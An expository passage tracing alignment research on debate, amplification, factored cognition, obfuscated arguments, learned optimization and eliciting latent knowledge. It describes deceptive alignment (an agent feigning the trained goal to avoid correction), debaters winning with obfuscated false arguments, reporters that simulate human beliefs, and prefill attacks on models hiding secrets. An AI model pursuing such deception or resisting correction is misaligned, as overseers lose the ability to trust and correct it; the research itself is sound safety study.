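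A debate experiment has to test whether the winning strategy is honest, not just whether honest debaters usually win. If the experimenters pick debaters at random, the liars may lose only because they lack practice. The question being debated needs an answer that the experimenters know and the judge does not, a plausible wrong answer, some facts the judge can check, and a full argument too long for one debater to write out.

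In one early trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because they couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

### Solving a problem without seeing it

Ought, a nonprofit, studied the decomposition assumption directly. It called the subject factored cognition, which Ought (July 2018) described as answering difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture".

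The first trials mostly used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it into simpler questions for others. According to Ought (December 2018), seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each produced only a few complete answers. A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours.

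In a second set of trials, people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes and then leaving notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of them. The result is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone, and some had to build on strangers' faulty code. Ought called these trials exploratory and was reluctant to draw conclusions. It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more time, but thought the trials had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

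### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task required extremely large trees of questions. Experts could already answer many questions well, so it made more sense to use their answers and look for a way to check them. Leike and colleagues had made the same choice in recursive reward modeling, which also relies on the evaluation assumption.

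In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible false one. The judge could ask them up to six further questions. The experts again gave one honest and one false answer to each, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

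Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. The trees of subquestions were still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree to follow a single branch and accept each other's answers everywhere else, which made the trials much more like debates.

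### Forty-nine film reviews

Ought's last experiment of this kind was smaller and easier to measure. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each participant saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. An argument passed only if every step passed.

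| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| True claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance when they had to guess, so the improvement came from the arguments. However, these figures depend on how several people's estimates for a step are combined and how high the combined estimate has to be, and Ought chose both after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, accuracy on the largest arguments fell from 69 to 55 percent. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step, and the data could not show whether the larger arguments were really better than the smaller ones.

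Requiring every step to pass can cause sound arguments to be rejected. If each sound step has an 85 percent chance of passing, an argument with four such steps passes only about half the time. Ought accepted this because it cared most about rejecting false claims.

Some false claims passed anyway, including one that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the critic was mocking immature adults. The full review made this clear, since one character was a college graduate and other details also suggested their age. But those details were scattered over the page and the rebuttal had to be a short quotation, so the second expert, who knew the claim was false, could not show it.

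Ought concluded that checking arguments in pieces could detect some bad ones, but was still brittle even for arguments of a few steps. In a later post, Ought said that it had ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and gone on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. The trials neither confirmed nor refuted the decomposition assumption, but they did show that splitting up a task takes a great deal of extra work and that important evidence can be lost between the pieces.

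### Physics debates at OpenAI

During the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but often mislead people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The judges, unlike the debaters, did not understand the physics. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, wanted honesty to have a clear advantage rather than a small statistical edge, so they set a target of more than 90 percent correct verdicts, with judges spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

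The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they did not work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question, and the judge soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A liar who spoke first could also set up the problem in a misleading way and then fill in the details with true statements. The honest debater then had to spend the whole debate attacking this framing and never got to present a better one.

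The team therefore replaced free discussion with rounds. In each round, both debaters give two to four claims supporting their position, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

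More changes followed as debaters found new ways to cheat. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the later ones.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater avoids questions and steers away from weak points | Each round is about one disputed claim from the round before |
| Every claim is true, but together they suggest something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
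| A word changes its meaning during the debate | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | A debater has to give up a little of its score to choose the next subject |
| A debater claims too much certainty | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last change was needed because exaggeration usually succeeds. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99 percent. The claim turns out to be true in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases the liar looks better informed than the honest debater. With a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points in each of those cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, so exaggerating lowers the liar's average score.

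### Cross-examination

Rounds made a different kind of cheating easier. When a debate narrows to one small claim, it loses the context that made the words clear. Suppose a liar says there are five primes from 1 to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar claims that three are between 1 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the first claim, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the honest debater disputes the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct if "between" includes both ends of the range, but the liar has counted 5 twice.

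The honest debater can expose this by asking whether "between" includes the ends, but a physics debate may have too many unclear words to settle within 250 characters. Cross-examination lets debaters ask these questions out of the judge's sight. A debater can question a copy of the opponent that was saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know what was argued later, so it can't adapt its answer to fit. If it says that "between" includes 5, the two counts overlap and don't add up to five different primes. If it says that 5 belongs only to the first range, there is just one prime in the second. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

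Since the team could not copy human debaters the way developers can copy an AI system, its substitute was to go back to an earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side, and continue from there. The team also proposed bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, it extends the problems debate can solve from those in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are so long that checking one can take exponential time. But this result, like the original theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

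Online workers who served as judges were often careless, so the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, because the experiment needed people who did not already know the answers.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported a way of cheating that none of these rules prevented, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong.

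Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody had found. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, because primality tests do not need to find the factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob knows from a primality test that it isn't. Its smaller factor can't exceed its square root, which is roughly 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice splits the candidates up to that limit into two halves and claims that the lower half contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding the factor. He has to guess, and Alice splits the half he picks in the same way. After about a thousand rounds, one candidate remains, and the judge checks whether it divides RSA-2048. It almost certainly doesn't, because Bob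 would have had to guess correctly every time. The judge therefore finds no error in Alice's argument, and she wins.

This debate has the same form as the one about counting primes from 1 to 16, but in that one Bob could always name a half in which Alice was wrong. The proof that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE depends on Bob doing this in every round. Debaters with limited computing power can still divide the problem, and the judge can still make the final check, but the proof fails because the honest debater may be unable to choose a part that contains the error.

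The judge can't safely reject an argument just because the opponent is sure that it contains a mistake, since a liar can say the same thing about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, one debater defends many steps and the other insists that some unknown step is wrong. Checking individual steps rarely shows the judge who is lying, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is right too. A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody can find a flaw will therefore sometimes believe liars, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting honest debaters who have complicated cases to make.

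### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, so a failure to find factors is not evidence for Alice. They worried more about ordinary arguments, because the same trick works whenever a debater can find related claims that are about as likely to be true as false.

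They gave a general recipe in terms of logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Together these would prove F. Exactly one of them is false, because "A implies F" is false only when A is true. Alice then supports each of the two claims in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. She now has four claims:

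1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

The table shows which claim is false in each case.

| A | B or C | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be. Every repetition doubles the number of claims, so after ten there are 1,024, and still only one is false. Alice doesn't have to know which one. The method works best when she doesn't, because then Bob, who knows only what she knows, doesn't either.

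In the physics debates, the statements were about forces and water levels instead of abstract letters. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked too similar to obfuscated ones for a judge to tell them apart. One honest argument about icebergs had grown to more than 20 claims, but only one of its branches had reached a point that a judge could settle. In some places the judge would have needed to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

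The researchers attributed the difficulty to how experts come to know things. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may see that one approach to a puzzle will work and another will get messy. She may be right nine times out of ten without being able to give a layperson a step-by-step proof. When she has to argue without relying on this intuition, the argument becomes long, and she can no longer use her experience to judge where it might go wrong.

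The evidence for this came from a few researchers working on a small set of puzzles. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding in 2020 was that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language, which suggested that AI systems might learn to do so too.

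Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness, so one debater must be able to write out the whole proof. This was a severe setback for the theory, because debate was supposed to handle problems far beyond that class.

### Why amplification has the same problem

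Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it still has questions that the model cannot answer. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes compared amplification and debate to the tree of questions in HCH, which debate explores more efficiently.

Suppose a person using amplification asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the question as Alice did. The model cannot find a factor. When asked whether a small enough range contains one, it will answer no, and it will nearly always be right. The person combines these answers, concludes that the number is prime, and trains the next model to give that answer. Splitting the question into the steps of a primality test would have given the right answer. But the two trees of subquestions can look equally good from the top, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to examine every branch.

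This example shows a serious limit of the decomposition assumption. The parts are smaller than the whole, but finding the false one is harder than answering the original question.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument if it was small enough for someone to find a single mistake by searching through it, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contained many mistakes. They believed that many important decisions had no supporting argument of either kind. For those decisions, developers would need some reason to trust what a model had learned from data, without checking each answer by debate.

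### Writing the whole argument down

A reader of the December post suggested that each debater write out a complete argument in advance and let the opponent quote from it. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The first theoretical answer to the obfuscation problem has the same restriction.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, one debater sets out every step of the reasoning in a form that people can judge. The other debater looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only the disputed step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Under the theorem, an honest debater with a feasible amount of computing power can always win, provided the full argument is short enough to produce. The first debater cannot hide a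 mistake behind questions that neither side can answer, because every step must be written out for the other to check.

For RSA-2048, this means Alice would have to list the candidate factors one at a time. She could never finish, so she could not make her case. Bob could easily write out the steps of his primality test.

Meeting the added condition takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also worked on, uses the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. In recursive debate, the system would have to explain only the parts that its opponent questioned. In doubly-efficient debate, it has to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism. A model may also reach a conclusion through a short computation that would be impossibly long when written out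 in steps a person could follow. Doubly-efficient debate therefore solves the problem for arguments that a debater can write out in full, but not for the longer ones that recursion was meant to handle.

### Putting a number on doubt

The 2025 protocol restores recursion but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

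In the RSA example, Bob knows that there is a factor but not where it is, so he gives each half a 50 percent chance of not containing it. Alice must now say which of these estimates is wrong, and in which direction. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she can't do better than Bob. She now loses because of this ignorance, which protected her in the older game.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest prover can always win this game if she can split the problem into parts she can solve and her argument is stable. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with about as much computing effort as the prover uses, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated.

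An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change how likely its conclusion is to be true. Suppose an honest argument needs 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Bob says each step is 99.9 percent likely to be right. Alice knows the true figure is 100 percent, but she gains almost nothing by correcting such a small error. Yet if the errors are independent, Bob's figure gives a 63 percent chance that at least one step is wrong, so the judge should reject the argument even though it is correct. Alice is better off defending a program with many overlapping tests, because it probably still works even if Bob has some doubt about each test.

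The main results also cover only questions for which the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check. The proof of these results requires Alice to settle on a strategy before Bob responds, because it constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice repeatedly against herself. Developers would need a training method that produces this kind of result.

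The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who worked on that version, found and fixed the error.

In theory, prover-estimator debate solves the part of the problem that matters most for safety, because a dishonest debater can no longer expect to win with an obfuscated argument. But the protocol also rejects honest debaters' arguments that are correct but delicate, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. These may include the long physics arguments of 2020, which depended on judges being almost certain of many steps. The two theoretical replies thus cover the two kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano had said people could trust, but neither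 establishes how many important decisions can be supported by such an argument.

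## Doubts about what training produces, 2019 to 2021

The trials with people tested whether a judge could reach the right verdict. In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and three colleagues raised a doubt that would remain even if every verdict were right. They argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a model trained on a perfect reward may still end up pursuing some other goal. Training selects models by their behaviour during training, and different goals can produce the same behaviour there.

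### Red doors and blue doors

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach a door earns the full reward, and so does an agent whose goal is to reach something red. If the developers then put each agent in a maze where the door is blue and some other object is red, the first goes to the door and the second goes to the red object. The second agent navigates the new maze just as skilfully as the first, but it pursues the wrong goal. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the rewards given in training were already correct.

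The argument concerns models that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues called such a model a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape, but it doesn't search for anything, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. People do search for ways to get what they want. Evolution selected them for spreading their genes, yet they care about food, company and avoiding pain, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison with evolution only as an analogy.

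"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is about whether the reward matches what the developers intend, and inner alignment is about whether the model's own goal matches the reward. A failure of inner alignment is one kind of reward-result gap, a problem Leike and colleagues had described the year before. Most of the work on debate and amplification, including all the effort to help judges, had been about outer alignment.

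Training might favour a wrong goal because it is easier to pursue. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. There are also many more wrong goals than right ones, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler.

Adding mazes with blue doors fixes this if someone thinks to vary the colour, but each new kind of maze rules out only some of the alternative goals. If a goal takes n bits to describe, there are about 2ⁿ shorter descriptions, or roughly a thousand for a 10-bit goal and a million for a 20-bit goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected it to be very difficult, though not impossible, to rule out every simpler alternative to a complicated goal.

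### Behaving well to avoid correction

A model might also learn what its developers reward and act accordingly, without adopting that goal. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a small grid. It earns reward for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two of its five runs are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the training process changes its goal to A for the remaining runs. The agent knows all this.

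| Agent's plan | Run 1 (training) | Run 2 (training) | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

The second plan serves the agent's goal better, and its advantage grows with the number of runs after training. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. Until training ends, the deceptive agent behaves exactly like one whose goal really is to reach A, so even an infallible judge would reward both equally.

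"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gave three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share the training objective to avoid being changed. The model's goal has to extend beyond its next update, or it has no reason to protect that goal. The model has to have some idea of what training selects for. It also has to expect the threat of being changed to end, or pretending gains it nothing. The paper separated the question of whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. It called deceptive alignment hypothetical and supported the idea with toy examples, not experiments.

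One possible defence is to select models by their inner workings as well as their behaviour. The inspector then has to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. If the inspector is also a trained model, the same doubts apply to its training. A footnote in the paper suggests that iterated amplification might end this regress, so amplification might help answer the objection even though the objection also applies to it.

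### What the 2018 papers had said

When they made the three proposals, researchers already knew that a good training signal might not be enough. Irving and colleagues had left the problem to other methods. Leike and colleagues had listed the reward-result gap as a challenge and given users the option of judging an agent's reasoning as well as its results, though they noted that this might be hard if people could not interpret the agent.

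The amplification paper even described it as a strength that the finished agent might reason differently from the person it learned from. Its experiment did not include the inspections that Christiano had described to Yudkowsky. Each proposal would therefore have needed another method to support the training assumption.

### Four questions for each proposal

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, tried to supply those further methods. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he complained that most writing on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling neglected inner alignment. He therefore combined each approach with tools for inspecting the model, and warned that the inventors of these approaches might not endorse his versions.

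He judged each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness means a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. The table gives his main points about the three proposals. For amplification, it covers the version that learns by imitation.

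| | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether HCH, the imaginary tree of people, is aligned | Very uncertain, because the tree contains trained models as well as people | Depends on whether honest, helpful advice is the best way to win |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether a person helped by an earlier model can detect deception | May be harder to check if agents plan over many steps | Debaters have to learn to inspect each other |
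| Training competitiveness | Probably good for reasoning, poor for fine motor control | Needs people's feedback but no demonstrations | Self-play works well in games, but human judges limit the data |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can always split up hard tasks | Can use ideas no person would have had | Strongest in theory |

Imitation does best on outer alignment because its ideal result is a tree made up only of people. If a model instead learns by seeking approval, the ideal tree also contains other approval-seeking models, and its behavior is hard to predict. Training on approval has a practical advantage, because judging an answer is assumed to be easier than producing one. But it also rewards a model for fooling the person who judges it, and perhaps for making its inner workings harder to inspect. Relying on the assumption that judging is easier may therefore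 make training easier but the result harder to trust.

Hubinger considered two ways to use inspection. In the first, a person and an earlier copy of the model periodically examine the new model. This may come too late, because a model that has already become deceptive could hide the evidence. In the second, the inspectors' verdicts become part of the training signal, which might steer the model away from deception before it starts. But this can also produce a model that passes inspection without being safe. Hubinger suggested checking for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's consequences.

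In debate, the second debater has to defend an answer it considers less likely to be right, so developers cannot simply forbid debaters to argue for things they don't believe. Debaters would also need practice at catching deception, which seems to require creating the deceptive models that developers want to avoid. OpenAI's Superalignment plan later included deliberately training misaligned models to test its methods.

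Hubinger did not say which proposal was best. He based his case for debate's performance on the theorem about cross-examination, but cautioned that it might make little difference in practice because real debaters are never arbitrarily strong. Seven months later, the obfuscated arguments problem gave a more specific reason for doubt. For inner alignment, nearly every proposal depended on tools for seeing what a neural network is doing, and the 2019 paper had said that the tools of the time were too limited to be used for selecting models.

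### The diamond in the vault

By the end of 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a problem that concerns the training assumption even more directly. A model may make its predictions using a fact that the people training it cannot observe, and the problem is how to train the model to report that fact.

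"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanical devices too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions with the highest predicted rating.

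An action might lead to a video of a safe diamond by keeping the diamond safe, or by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. People would rate the videos equally highly. More cameras might help for a while, but a system searching for highly rated videos could find ways to defeat those too. However, if the predictor can predict exactly what a camera will show after tampering, its calculations must contain information about the tampering.

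The researchers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it will then answer honestly in harder cases, but two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

The first, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in the room, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and gives the matching description. The second, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

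| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If training contains only cases like the first two, nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. As with the red doors, the two models behave differently only on cases unlike those in the training data, but here those are also the cases where people most need a truthful answer.

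### Better-informed judges

The report's first attempt is to train on harder cases, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then reveals what really happened. Suppose the software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitated this observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitated an observer who checks all hundred would do well in training and still fail when an AI system exploited some principle of physics that no person understands.

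The next strategy is to give people AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that people can understand more of what happens in the vault and label harder cases correctly. Developers might train these assistants using any of the earlier proposals (debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling). Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these methods might fail, but assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants do science as well as their abilities allow and describe their findings honestly.

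Even so, they found a counterexample, which they summarized as "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, does not have to produce ideas that people can follow. For example, training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources than training a system that could explain to people why each protein folds as it does.

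The predictor may therefore contain knowledge that the assistants could not pass on to people within the budget. A bad reporter could imitate people who have had all the help the budget allows. People and their assistants would find no fault with its answers in training, but it would still fail to report tampering that relied on the missing knowledge.

This counterexample depends on the competitiveness assumption. The researchers wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without safety measures. If the amount of computation did not matter, assistants might be able to explain far more of what the predictor contains. But a developer who spent that much computation on explanation might fall behind one who did not.

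A third strategy would use computers to search for the description of the world that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. This might recover the missing knowledge, but the best description might not contain anything recognizable as a diamond or a robber. People could then predict the video very well and still be unable to answer the question they care about.

### Looking for a rule that favours honesty

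Because better data did not settle the matter, the researchers looked for training rules that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters gave the same answers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One prize-winning idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video and can't be detected. The direct translator reports the theft every time, while the human simulator suddenly switches from reporting the theft to denying it.

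ARC objected that the predictor might store its information in a form like sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence very little but reverses its meaning. Two states of the predictor could then be almost identical while representing very different worlds, and the penalty would apply to the honest reporter too. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the objections ARC had already listed, even if ARC then thought of a new one.

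### How Christiano's research changed

At OpenAI, Christiano had worked on ways to give a model a better supervisor. After exploring the obstacles to debate and amplification, he concluded that the most severe ones would remain even if those methods worked as intended. He turned to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its supervisor, even with help, cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center called this problem central to alignment in *ARC's first technical report*.

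Christiano kept amplification in the plan he sketched with colleagues, in which a person with AI assistance scores possible futures and the scores train a reward model. The honest reporter supplies facts the person needs, such as whether the people in a predicted future are alive and well. The researchers believed that eliciting these facts was much of the plan's difficulty. They also hoped that the same techniques would help with deceptive alignment, because developers there also have to favour an honest model over a different one with the same score. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

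His way of working also changed. In 2018 he had wanted experimental feedback from existing systems, but ARC did its research on paper, as a game between a builder, who proposed a training method, and a breaker, who looked for a case in which it would fail. A single plausible case defeated the method, even if it was unlikely.

### Does a method have to work in every case?

This standard may be stricter than practice requires. The counterexamples show that training can fail to produce an honest reporter, but not that it usually will. The report also describes two reasons for optimism. The problem may be easy, for example because models trained on simple questions go on to answer hard ones honestly. Or debate and recursive reward modeling may only need to work for systems of moderate ability, which could then help solve the problem for stronger ones. The Superalignment plan later relied on a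 version of this second hope.

Christiano and colleagues replied that a method that works for systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also thought it might be easier to find a method that works in every case than one that works in practice, because researchers can test an idea on paper much faster than by experiment.

Another reply is to look inside the model. If a single unit in the network tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could read it directly without training a reporter. Hubinger's versions of the three proposals depended on tools for looking inside models. Christiano and colleagues agreed that this could work in simple cases, but they worried that a familiar idea might sometimes correspond to a very complicated pattern in the network. Researchers looking for such a pattern might find one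 that fits their expectations but doesn't reflect what the predictor uses. They would need a rule for choosing between interpretations, much like the rule they needed for choosing between reporters.

How often models hide what they know is an empirical question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model replied as if it knew the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then used various techniques to try to guess the secret.

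The most effective techniques used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the opening words of a reply, such as "The user's gender is", and the model completes it. Their success is encouraging for anyone who wants to find out what a model knows, because prefilling requires no access to the model's inner workings.

The experiment is easier than the vault problem in two ways. The secrets were simple facts that people can understand, and Cywiński and colleagues could tell whether a guess was right because they had chosen the secrets. They had also trained the models to deny these facts, so the results do not show how often ordinary training leads to such denials. The results also do not show whether a model would behave well only under observation, as a deceptively aligned one would. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how a model acts when it sees signs that someone is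 watching with how it acts when it believes that nobody is.

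## Assisted evaluation with language models, from 2021

By 2021 language models could summarize text and find faults in answers, and soon they could also debate. Researchers began testing the 2018 proposals with models in the roles that people had played in the trials at Ought and OpenAI.

This kind of experiment requires a model that can do something its judge can't. Researchers can hide information from the judge, such as a story that only the model may read, or choose a task that the judge can see in full but lacks the skill to do well. Tests with hidden information are weaker evidence for the 2018 proposals, which are for systems more skilled than their overseers. An honest debater can supply missing information by quoting it, but quoting isn't enough when the judge has the full text and can't follow the reasoning.

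### Summarizing books from summaries

OpenAI's first large test was of the decomposition assumption. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels under the supervision of people who had not read them. Christiano managed the team with Leike, who was by then at OpenAI.

A program cuts the book into sections, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins about a dozen summaries at a time for the model to summarize, and this repeats until one summary is left. If each step shortens the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model also receives summaries of earlier sections so that it can identify the characters.

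People first wrote sample summaries for the model to copy. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team trained it on these choices by the method used for the backflip. Someone who judges a summary near the top of the tree reads only the summaries directly below it. Reading the entire book instead would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of feedback. Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modeling, with the large simplification that the program splits every book in the same way, so nobody has to work out how to divide the task.

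"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" finally tested its models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were not in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 percent got a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores, but on average they scored much higher than the model's, which often read like lists of events.

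Splitting the text caused some of the faults. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. An early detail in a detective story may seem too trivial to include in a summary until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through dozens of small remarks, none of which belongs in a chapter summary. Ought had lost evidence in the same way when it split up film reviews.

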